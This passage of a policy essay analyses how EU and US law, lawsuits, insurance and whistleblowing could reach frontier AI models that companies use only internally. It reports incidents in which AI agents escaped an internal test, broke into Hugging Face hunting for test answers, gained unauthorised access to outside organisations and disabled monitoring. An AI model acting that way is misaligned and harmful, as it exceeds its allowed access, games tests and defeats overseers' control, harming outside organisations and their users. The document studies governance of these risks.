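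Internal versions can also be riskier than the ones customers see. Companies often use versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Staff may let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

Keeping a model in-house also weakens the penalties. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market has no effect on a company that never sold it there. The hypothetical company would then face only the maximum fine of $0.9 billion, less than half its $2 billion gain.

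### Rules that begin at release

Lawmakers had sensible reasons to start regulating models at release. Release is a public event with a date, it exposes customers to the product, and rules that begin there leave researchers free to experiment. In California, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and it doesn't have to publish a report on the model until then. If staff began using a model in January and customers in October, the company could use it for nine months before the report was due, and it would never have to publish one if it never released the model.

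A much stricter law could have the same weakness. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the US Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years, and only a whistleblower or a later release would reveal it.

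### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared this bill with the EU's rules and the California and New York laws as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps in all four, to varying degrees.

Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so it is unclear when the requirement applies. "Extensively" might mean that fifty engineers use the model every day, or five thousand. A model can also go from experiment to everyday tool so gradually that nobody could name the day the company deployed it.

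Assessments also fail to keep up with changing systems. The state laws provide for quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice calls for new evaluations when a model gets more computing power or new tools, but the company decides which changes are material. Suppose it ignores any improvement below 10%, and its staff make the model 3% better every week. No single week's change would count, yet after thirteen weeks the model would be 47% better.

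The third gap is unequal information. An authority can usually demand details only from a company it knows the law covers, but the company holds the facts that would settle this, such as training compute and capabilities. Regulators in other industries don't depend so heavily on the company. American nuclear inspectors work at the plants and have live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

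Legislators could clarify the scope with functional criteria, such as whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria fit the risk well, but the authority would depend on the company for the information to apply them. Legislators could instead set a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing a company can use to run a model before duties begin. A threshold is easier to verify and harder to game, but it may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

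Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, and a model uses 2 × 10^12 operations to process each token (a word or part of a word). If a thousand engineers each have an AI agent that processes 10 million tokens a day, together the agents reach the limit in 50 days. A program that sorts customers' emails would reach it just as fast if it processed as many tokens. A project to design a pathogen might need only 100 million tokens, which would use 0.02% of the limit.

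Kwon and Casper don't choose between the mechanical threshold and functional criteria. The threshold works better against a company that is hiding something, because an authority can check the company's claims about computing against chip counts and electricity use. Functional criteria could be added to cover dangerous uses that take little computing.

### What companies must report about internal use

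The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both cover internal use, but in different ways. The EU code is voluntary and sets out how providers can meet the AI Act's binding duties.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must assess | Large-scale risks over the model's whole life, including before release | Catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight |
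| What the authority receives about a model nobody has released | A general description of the company's safety processes; reports of serious incidents | Confidential summaries of the risk assessments; reports of critical safety incidents, stating whether internal use was involved |
| How often | After a serious incident; a detailed model report is due only at release, with updates after material changes | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets; incident reports as incidents occur |
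| Who receives it | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services |

If a company used a model internally for a year without an incident and never released it, California would normally receive four summaries, while the AI Office might receive nothing about that model. The EU's model reports are much more detailed than those summaries and include evaluation results, but the company must provide them only when it places a model on the market.

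The summaries California receives omit the underlying test data, and officials cannot check them. The AI Office can demand access to a model, but only if it knows the model exists. California and the AI Office could help each other, but SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and does not list foreign authorities.

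### Europe's first test

The first dispute over whether the AI Act applies inside the laboratory began with accidents that AI companies disclosed. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

More than 30 companies received the AI Office's August requests for information. The Commission did not name any of them until October, when Henna Virkkunen told news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both American companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office had judged insufficient.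 Virkkunen said on 9 October that the questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Accounts differ on when the two companies were first asked for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) gives October, while Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists both among the recipients of requests in August.

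In November the Commission also asked where the incidents had affected the EU and asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, Stanciuc reports. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

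The Office has also had to rely on outsiders. OpenAI notified it of the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers made that incident public in September, alleging that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation and described the agents' tasks as harmless.

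The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" but does not make clear how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may not have broken any rule. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Does the research exemption cover an escaped model?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Huxiu adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, the Act does not cover an unreleased model during testing, regardless of how the model behaves.

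Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes that view. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it was a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission likens the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

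Scannell has the better argument about a model that nobody has released. "Placing on the market" describes something a company does, and a company whose agent escapes has not offered it to anyone. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have a rule for escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one.

The Commission has a stronger case if it focuses on the company's duties rather than the moment of escape. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

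It may also matter which models were involved. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful, unreleased model. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, the exemption would no longer cover it. An incident involving only unreleased models would test the exemption more directly.

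### Everyday use is not testing

When staff rely on a model for daily work, the company is no longer just testing it, which raises a separate legal question. The Act treats supplying a system for a company's "own use" in the EU as putting it into service. Kwon and Casper therefore think Article 2(8) may not exempt internal deployment at all, since it covers only what happens before deployment. They also think Article 2(6), which exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, should not cover a system that speeds up the development of commercial models.

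The Act's general scope provision mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, so it may not cover models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper address this with recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts the system into service. Internal use normally involves such a system, since staff connect the model to tools and data.

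The same recital also supports the opposite view, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say this describes a model it uses as a research assistant, though the argument is weaker if the model writes the code for the developer's next product. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind courts as articles do.

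Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act. But a laboratory whose staff use a model only in California could argue that the model is not in service in the EU. The official's assurance about testing also lets a company describe a lot of work as testing. If the Commission acts only after a model escapes, it will miss a secret model that stays under control.

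### Regulating the company instead

These disputes arise because the law attaches duties to a particular model at a particular stage. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching those duties to the company instead. Its illustrative text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Banks are regulated partly in this way, because the risk of a financial product depends on how the bank behaves after selling it.

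A covered company might have to regularly disclose any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Between disclosures, it might have to report decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability. Nobody would need to decide whether a model was new, or whether staff were using it "extensively". Leaving a secret model with a major new capability out of the disclosures would itself be a violation.

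Spending is also harder to hide than a file of weights, since it passes through banks and suppliers and appears in the accounts that investors read. Training compute is harder to count than spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed runs or the computing used to generate training data, and they warn that companies could exploit this ambiguity to stay under a threshold.

The main penalties in state law miss well-funded laboratories with little revenue, but a spending test could cover them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, the laboratory Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32 billion and has a website of about 320 words.

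But $1 billion is a high threshold. The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would take about 69 million chip-hours, or $138 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A company could pay for seven such runs in a year and stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller firms, and that they have no very good answer to this. They suggest that a law could also cover any developer that had trained a single model above a compute threshold, which would bring back some of the counting problems but close much of this gap.

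A company might also try to divide its spending among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. The drawback for honest companies is a wider duty that covers low-risk projects and puts more of their secrets in government files.

When the law regulates the company, the authority knows whom to question but not whether the answers are true. The FRONTIER bill in Congress would create a public federal register of large frontier developers and make them disclose their owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would help officials find the companies, but not their undeclared models. A duty to disclose dangerous capabilities could discourage a company from looking for them, unless the law also required it to test for them.

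Company-wide rules would make one stronger penalty easier to justify. Kwon and Casper suggest restricting a developer's outside sales until it shows that its internal systems comply. If the invented company earned a fifth of its $30 billion turnover in the EU, a three-month suspension of its sales there would cost it up to $1.5 billion. The maximum fine would bring the total to $2.4 billion, so an 83% chance of detection would deter the company even if it kept the whole gain from its secret model. A regulator might hesitate to impose the suspension, though, because it would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

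## Can lawsuits deter AI developers?

Laws written for frontier AI may not cover a model that is never released, but general tort law can. If a company's experiment damages someone else's computers, the owner can sue even if the company never planned to sell the model. The owner doesn't need funding from a legislature or permission from a government that is worried about trade. In November 2026 California used two general laws, both much older than modern AI, to sue OpenAI over an internal test that went wrong.

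### Five kinds of claim

Someone harmed by a developer's carelessness would ordinarily sue for negligence, and would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Few standards for testing frontier models are settled, so experts would disagree about what a reasonable developer would have done. Common practice in the industry is relevant but isn't decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios even though most tugs had none, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt new devices.

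Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts traditionally apply this standard to activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting. A developer that had followed every known precaution would still have to pay for harm caused by an escaped model. This would give it a reason to look for better precautions and to run fewer dangerous experiments.

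The table gives the usual American rules, with California's for the last two claims.

| Claim | Who may sue | What the plaintiff must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone the developer harmed | Lack of reasonable care, which caused the harm | Damages |
| Strict liability | Someone the activity harmed | An abnormally dangerous activity, which caused the harm | Damages |
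| Product liability | Someone a product harmed | A defect in how the product was made, its design or its warnings, which caused the harm | Damages |
| Public nuisance | Public officials; private parties only if they suffered a special injury | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | An end to the nuisance, at the defendant's expense |
| Unfair competition | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private parties that lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | An injunction and repayment; for public officials, also civil penalties |

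Product liability applies only when someone has supplied a product, so it is little use against a model that a company keeps for itself. The EU is strengthening it for released models. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses.

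### What the chatbot cases have settled

Most of the law on AI developers' liability so far comes from lawsuits over harm that chatbots allegedly caused. In the best-known ruling, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its answers, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict or ruling on appeal.

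Developers have also won in court. In the same month as the Florida ruling, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the statements had not believed them.

By November 2026, at least eight state governments were also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Florida's Attorney General bases the state's complaint on its consumer protection statute and on common law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the state also wants a court to declare ChatGPT and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a public nuisance, and OpenAI is trying to keep the case away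 from a state jury.

These early rulings establish that a developer can face trial over the design of a released product, but they don't settle how much care it owes the public while it is still experimenting. The plaintiffs in these cases also already had much of the evidence, because the conversations were on the victims' own phones and computers, whereas nobody outside the company has a transcript of what an internal model did.

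### Suing before the harm

People normally can't sue for damages until someone has suffered harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. Public nuisance and unfair competition law let a court intervene earlier by ordering a company to stop a practice.

Four nonprofits are trying to use this power against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco on 12 November, accuses the companies of endangering the public. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the suit alleges five unlawful practices, including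 the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. A harder problem is that California judges can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy, as ordering a halt to frontier AI clearly would.

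If the nonprofits won a court order anyway, any of the five companies that then secretly trained a forbidden model would be in contempt, which can bring heavy fines and even jail. But the order would bind only the companies they sued, and someone would still have to find the training run.

### California v. OpenAI

California's case is narrower and starts from an actual incident, the July breach of Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The state says about 700 agents were involved, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

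Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

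The state accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public with assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. The state also claims that the testing is a public nuisance.

The first claim looks easier to prove, since a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its own records. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. OpenAI could reply that it had also warned the public about the risks, or that some of its assurances were too general to mislead anybody.

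Public nuisance claims are less predictable. In 2017 a California appeals court held three paint companies responsible for the lead paint in older homes, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it did not think nuisance law covered the sale of a lawful product. California's complaint against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance case, such as one over factory smoke, because it concerns the company's own activity. But smoke affects a whole neighbourhood, whereas the agents broke into particular organisations' computers. The state argues that another escape could endanger almost anything connected to the internet.

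OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. The *T.J. Hooper* ruling suggests that similar problems at other developers would not excuse OpenAI, though they would help it argue that better containment was not yet feasible.

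The allegations remain unproved. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) was published a week after the filing, and the latest development it reports is a newsletter in which Bonta repeated the allegations.

### How much could OpenAI lose?

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. The state is also seeking an injunction, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

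The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted 80 loss-of-control incidents, the maximum for both defendants combined would be $400,000, a negligible sum for any frontier developer. If it counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a companion law on false advertising, at $1,250 for each violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

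Disgorgement could matter more than the penalties, because a lower chance of being caught is enough to deter a company that would have to give up its gains. But a court would have to work out which profits came from unsafe testing. A developer that runs at a loss may have no profits to give up, even if the testing put it a year ahead of its rivals.

An injunction might be the most valuable result of a lawsuit for the public. California's law on frontier AI gives officials no right to enter a developer's premises, but a judge who found a violation could order changes to the developer's testing and appoint an outside monitor to check them. Volkswagen had to accept an independent monitor when it pleaded guilty over its emissions software. OpenAI might agree to something similar in a settlement, which would give California a form of inspection that its legislature never enacted.

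A copyright case shows how costly a private suit can be. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the full sum, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so the authors didn't have to prove how much each of them had lost. The settlement covered hundreds of thousands of works. No comparable law sets damages for running a dangerous experiment.

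### Forcing documents into the open

The copyright case also exposed hidden conduct. The writers who sued began with a collection of pirated books that AI developers were already known to use. In June 2025, a judge described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from two other sources.

Evidence like this comes out through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. In California, a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence by treating disputed facts as proved against it. That is a stronger threat than a fixed fine for refusing to answer, because the company may lose the case as a result.

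Discovery can also help regulators. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer sued the chemical company DuPont over the deaths of his cattle. His lawyer obtained more than 100,000 pages of documents, found that DuPont had long studied the hazards of a chemical called PFOA, and sent the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the agency's claims that the company had withheld information about PFOA's risks.

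In the OpenAI case, California alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, Xinhua reports. There could be an innocent explanation, since some of the incidents may have been trivial or the two counts may use different definitions. The state alleges that OpenAI won't provide the details that would settle this.

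On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding an account of the breach. The coalition said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could decline this request more easily than a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, which California served on 30 September. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

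Once a state sues a developer, it can ask a judge to order fuller answers. It may still have trouble learning about an unrelated secret model, because discovery has to concern the subject of the case. Judges often keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never see the most important documents. If the parties settle early, the company may never have to hand those documents over.

Discovery can begin only after someone has a reason to sue. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation into an incident that was already public. The European inquiries started from the same accidents. If the agents had broken into an organisation that didn't notice, California might have had nothing to investigate, and by the state's account OpenAI might not have known either. A well-contained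 model that staff secretly use for research injures nobody, so there is no victim to bring a lawsuit.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Even a plaintiff who finds the violation and wins can collect no more than the defendant owns. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, shows that a company takes too little care when it could cause harm greater than its assets, because it can lose only those assets however great the harm.

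For example, take a developer with $100 billion in assets whose experiments have a 0.2% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. Better containment that halved the risk would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, so society would benefit if the company spent anything up to that amount on it. But under strict liability the company can lose only $100 billion, so halving the risk saves it just $100 million a year, and it will spend no more than that on containment. A laboratory with $1 billion in assets would spend at most $1 million a year.

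A negligence rule deters somewhat better here. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so taking care removes its whole expected liability of $200 million, not just half of it. This is why limited assets weaken care less under negligence than under strict liability, as Shavell found. The advantage disappears if the court can't tell whether the company took care, which is likely when the company controls the records of a secret experiment.

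Neither rule comes close to $10 billion, and a larger fine would not help, since the company can't pay that either. Shavell's analysis therefore supports rules that apply before the harm, such as safety regulation, minimum assets or compulsory insurance. This argument applies less to ordinary accidents, because a company worth hundreds of billions can easily pay for a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Liability gives such a company a full incentive to prevent that kind of harm if victims detect it and sue.

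### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He favors strict liability for harms that arise from the dangerous nature of advanced AI, and punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would also award them when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

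If one experiment in 100,000 causes $10 trillion of harm that nobody could pay for, the expected loss is $100 million per experiment. If one experiment in 20 causes a small accident of the same kind, each accident should in principle cost the developer an extra $2 billion ($100 million divided by 0.05). On average, developers then pay for the whole risk while they still have the money. The small accident has to be related to the large one. A court can learn little about the risk of losing control of AI from a chatbot's libel, but a good deal more from a breach by agents that escaped from a test.

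The weak point is the one-in-100,000 probability, because nobody has observed the catastrophe and a jury would have to choose between experts' guesses. At one in a million, the right award falls to $200 million, and at one in 10,000 it rises to $20 billion. Supporters can reply that the present law charges companies nothing for this risk, which is certainly too little. That is a good reason to charge something, but companies find it hard to plan around a penalty that could vary a hundredfold.

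American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the victim of a breach lost $5 million, a developer would normally pay at most about $45 million in punitive damages. If one experiment in 20 leads to an accident, that adds an expected cost of $2.25 million to each experiment, about 2% of what Weil's approach requires in this example. The limit isn't absolute, since the Court has sometimes let judges consider harm that could have happened. A legislature could also turn the award into a civil penalty, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines too.

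Weil's approach works only if small accidents happen before large ones and someone hears about them. It also gives the victim and the developer a strong reason to settle privately. A company facing a possible $2 billion award would be willing to pay a victim many times their losses to stay out of court. The payment would still deter the company to some extent, but the regulator and the public would learn nothing.

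### Would insurers check on developers?

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Insurers risk their own money, so they have a reason to examine a developer's safety measures and charge more when they are poor. The developer would then pay now for a risk it might otherwise ignore. In later work, Shavell found that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it, but can reduce it when they can't, because careless companies then pay the same price for coverage as careful ones.

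A developer with a secret model would probably hide it from its insurer as well. The insurer could then refuse to pay the developer's claims, as insurers often can when a customer has lied about something important. Insurance could therefore make hiding a model financially riskier, but an insurer is no better equipped than a regulator to find an undeclared data centre.

Insurers may also be unable to cover the worst AI incidents. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* reports that, before going public, Anthropic warned investors there might be no single insurer with the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits, citing a version of the filing from November, describe a stronger warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk. If either warning is correct, developers could not meet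 a legal duty to insure against the worst case, so the duty would amount to a ban.

The American nuclear industry offers a compromise. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators would have to contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' secret experiments. But the nuclear scheme also limits what the industry has to pay, so the public bears any costs above that limit.

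### Does liability make companies write less down?

The more a document could harm a company in court, the less the company wants to create it. Google told a court it would preserve evidence in a competition case, but it automatically deleted employees' internal chats after 24 hours unless the employees chose to keep them. A federal judge criticised the practice in 2023 and allowed the jury to assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found against the company.

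Plaintiffs in the new lawsuits are using AI developers' candid statements about risk against them. Bonta quotes OpenAI's October report that internal agents were able to disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The nonprofits base much of their argument on warnings by Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and researchers at Google DeepMind. A company lawyer who reads these complaints might well advise the safety team to publish less or to test for fewer dangerous abilities.

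Avoiding tests or records also creates legal risk. In a negligence case, a developer looks careless if it never tested for an obvious danger, and worse if it deleted its test results. Developers covered by the new state laws must also report certain incidents. The effect of liability on record-keeping is therefore uncertain, and probably worst for findings that no law clearly requires a company to report, such as many near misses in internal tests.

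American law already protects some people and companies that fix or report safety problems. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar rule for AI could protect the report itself but still let victims prove the same facts with other evidence.

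Protecting companies that report near misses would also require a much heavier penalty for concealment. If an unreported near miss has a one in four chance of being discovered, a company saves money on average by hiding it unless the penalty for concealment is more than four times the cost of an honest report. Weil's damages would make concealment harder to deter if they applied equally to companies that report and companies that don't. At $2 billion per accident, a developer that reported 80 accidents could owe $160 billion, while one that hid them all might pay nothing.

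## Will insiders report hidden development?

A secret model that stays under control injures nobody, so there is no victim who could sue. But anyone who works on it could tell an authority. Suppose 200 employees know about a hidden project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that they all keep quiet is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so the project has an 87% chance of exposure. If only 20 people know, the chance of exposure is 18%.

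The hypothetical company from the earlier examples complies if it faces at least a 69% chance of paying the fine and losing its whole gain. If insider reports were the only way it could be caught, at least 117 people would have to know the secret for the risk to be that high. But the authority must also prove the violations that insiders expose. If it could prove only three-quarters of them, even 200 insiders would produce just a 65% chance of punishment.

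The 1% is a guess, and it may be much too high. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, to estimate how often people who know a secret reveal it. His lowest figure was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 200 employees would expose a project less than once in a thousand years. Many of the people he counted probably didn't know the incriminating part, so the rate among those who did was higher. Volkswagen is a closer comparison. The company admitted that about 40 employees had destroyed documents connected with its emissions fraud. At 1% each, 40 people would have a 33% chance of exposing a scheme, and Volkswagen's lasted about a decade.

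### Why colleagues keep quiet together

Employees on one project share managers, lawyers and beliefs about whether the work is justified, so their decisions about reporting it aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole team approves of the secrecy and nobody would report it, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but with 200 people the chance of exposure is 49%, compared with 87% if they decided independently, and hiring more people couldn't raise it above 50%. A company can lower the chance of exposure further by picking loyal staff for the project.

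Each member of a large team can also hope that somebody else will report. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose each of N employees values exposure at b and would lose a smaller amount, c, by reporting. An employee is undecided only if c equals b times the chance that nobody else reports. If each stays silent with probability q, then q^(N−1) = c/b, and the chance that everyone stays silent is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If c is 30% of b, that chance is 9% for two employees, 28% for 20 and 30% for 200. In this model, a bigger team is slightly more likely to keep the secret, and an authority gains far more by reducing what employees lose by reporting.

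Companies can also limit how many people know enough to report hidden development. An employee has to know both that the project exists and that the company hasn't declared it. Engineers tend to know about the project, while lawyers tend to know what the company has declared. A project with 200 engineers might have only 20 people who have seen both the model and the filings. Legislators could partly fix this at little expense by requiring developers to show technical staff what they have declared.

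Automation may further reduce the number of people who could report hidden development. AI already writes most of the code at some frontier developers, and if agents took over the work of 180 of the 200 employees, the chance of exposure would drop from 87% to 18%. An agent could in principle report the company, but the company decides whom the agent can contact.

Insiders may also stay silent for fear of losing money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its help, which gives the employer leverage even over people who have left. An engineer with a 30% chance of losing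 $2 million in shares faces an expected loss of $600,000, and she could also lose her salary and, in some cases, her visa.

Confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March finding to this effect by the US Government Accountability Office. American securities regulators therefore treat imposing such an agreement as a violation even if it silences no one, and one case in 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

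### Who exposes frauds and cartels

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees accounted for 17% of the revelations, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

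Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. In healthcare, where companies do much of their business with the government, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without the rewards.

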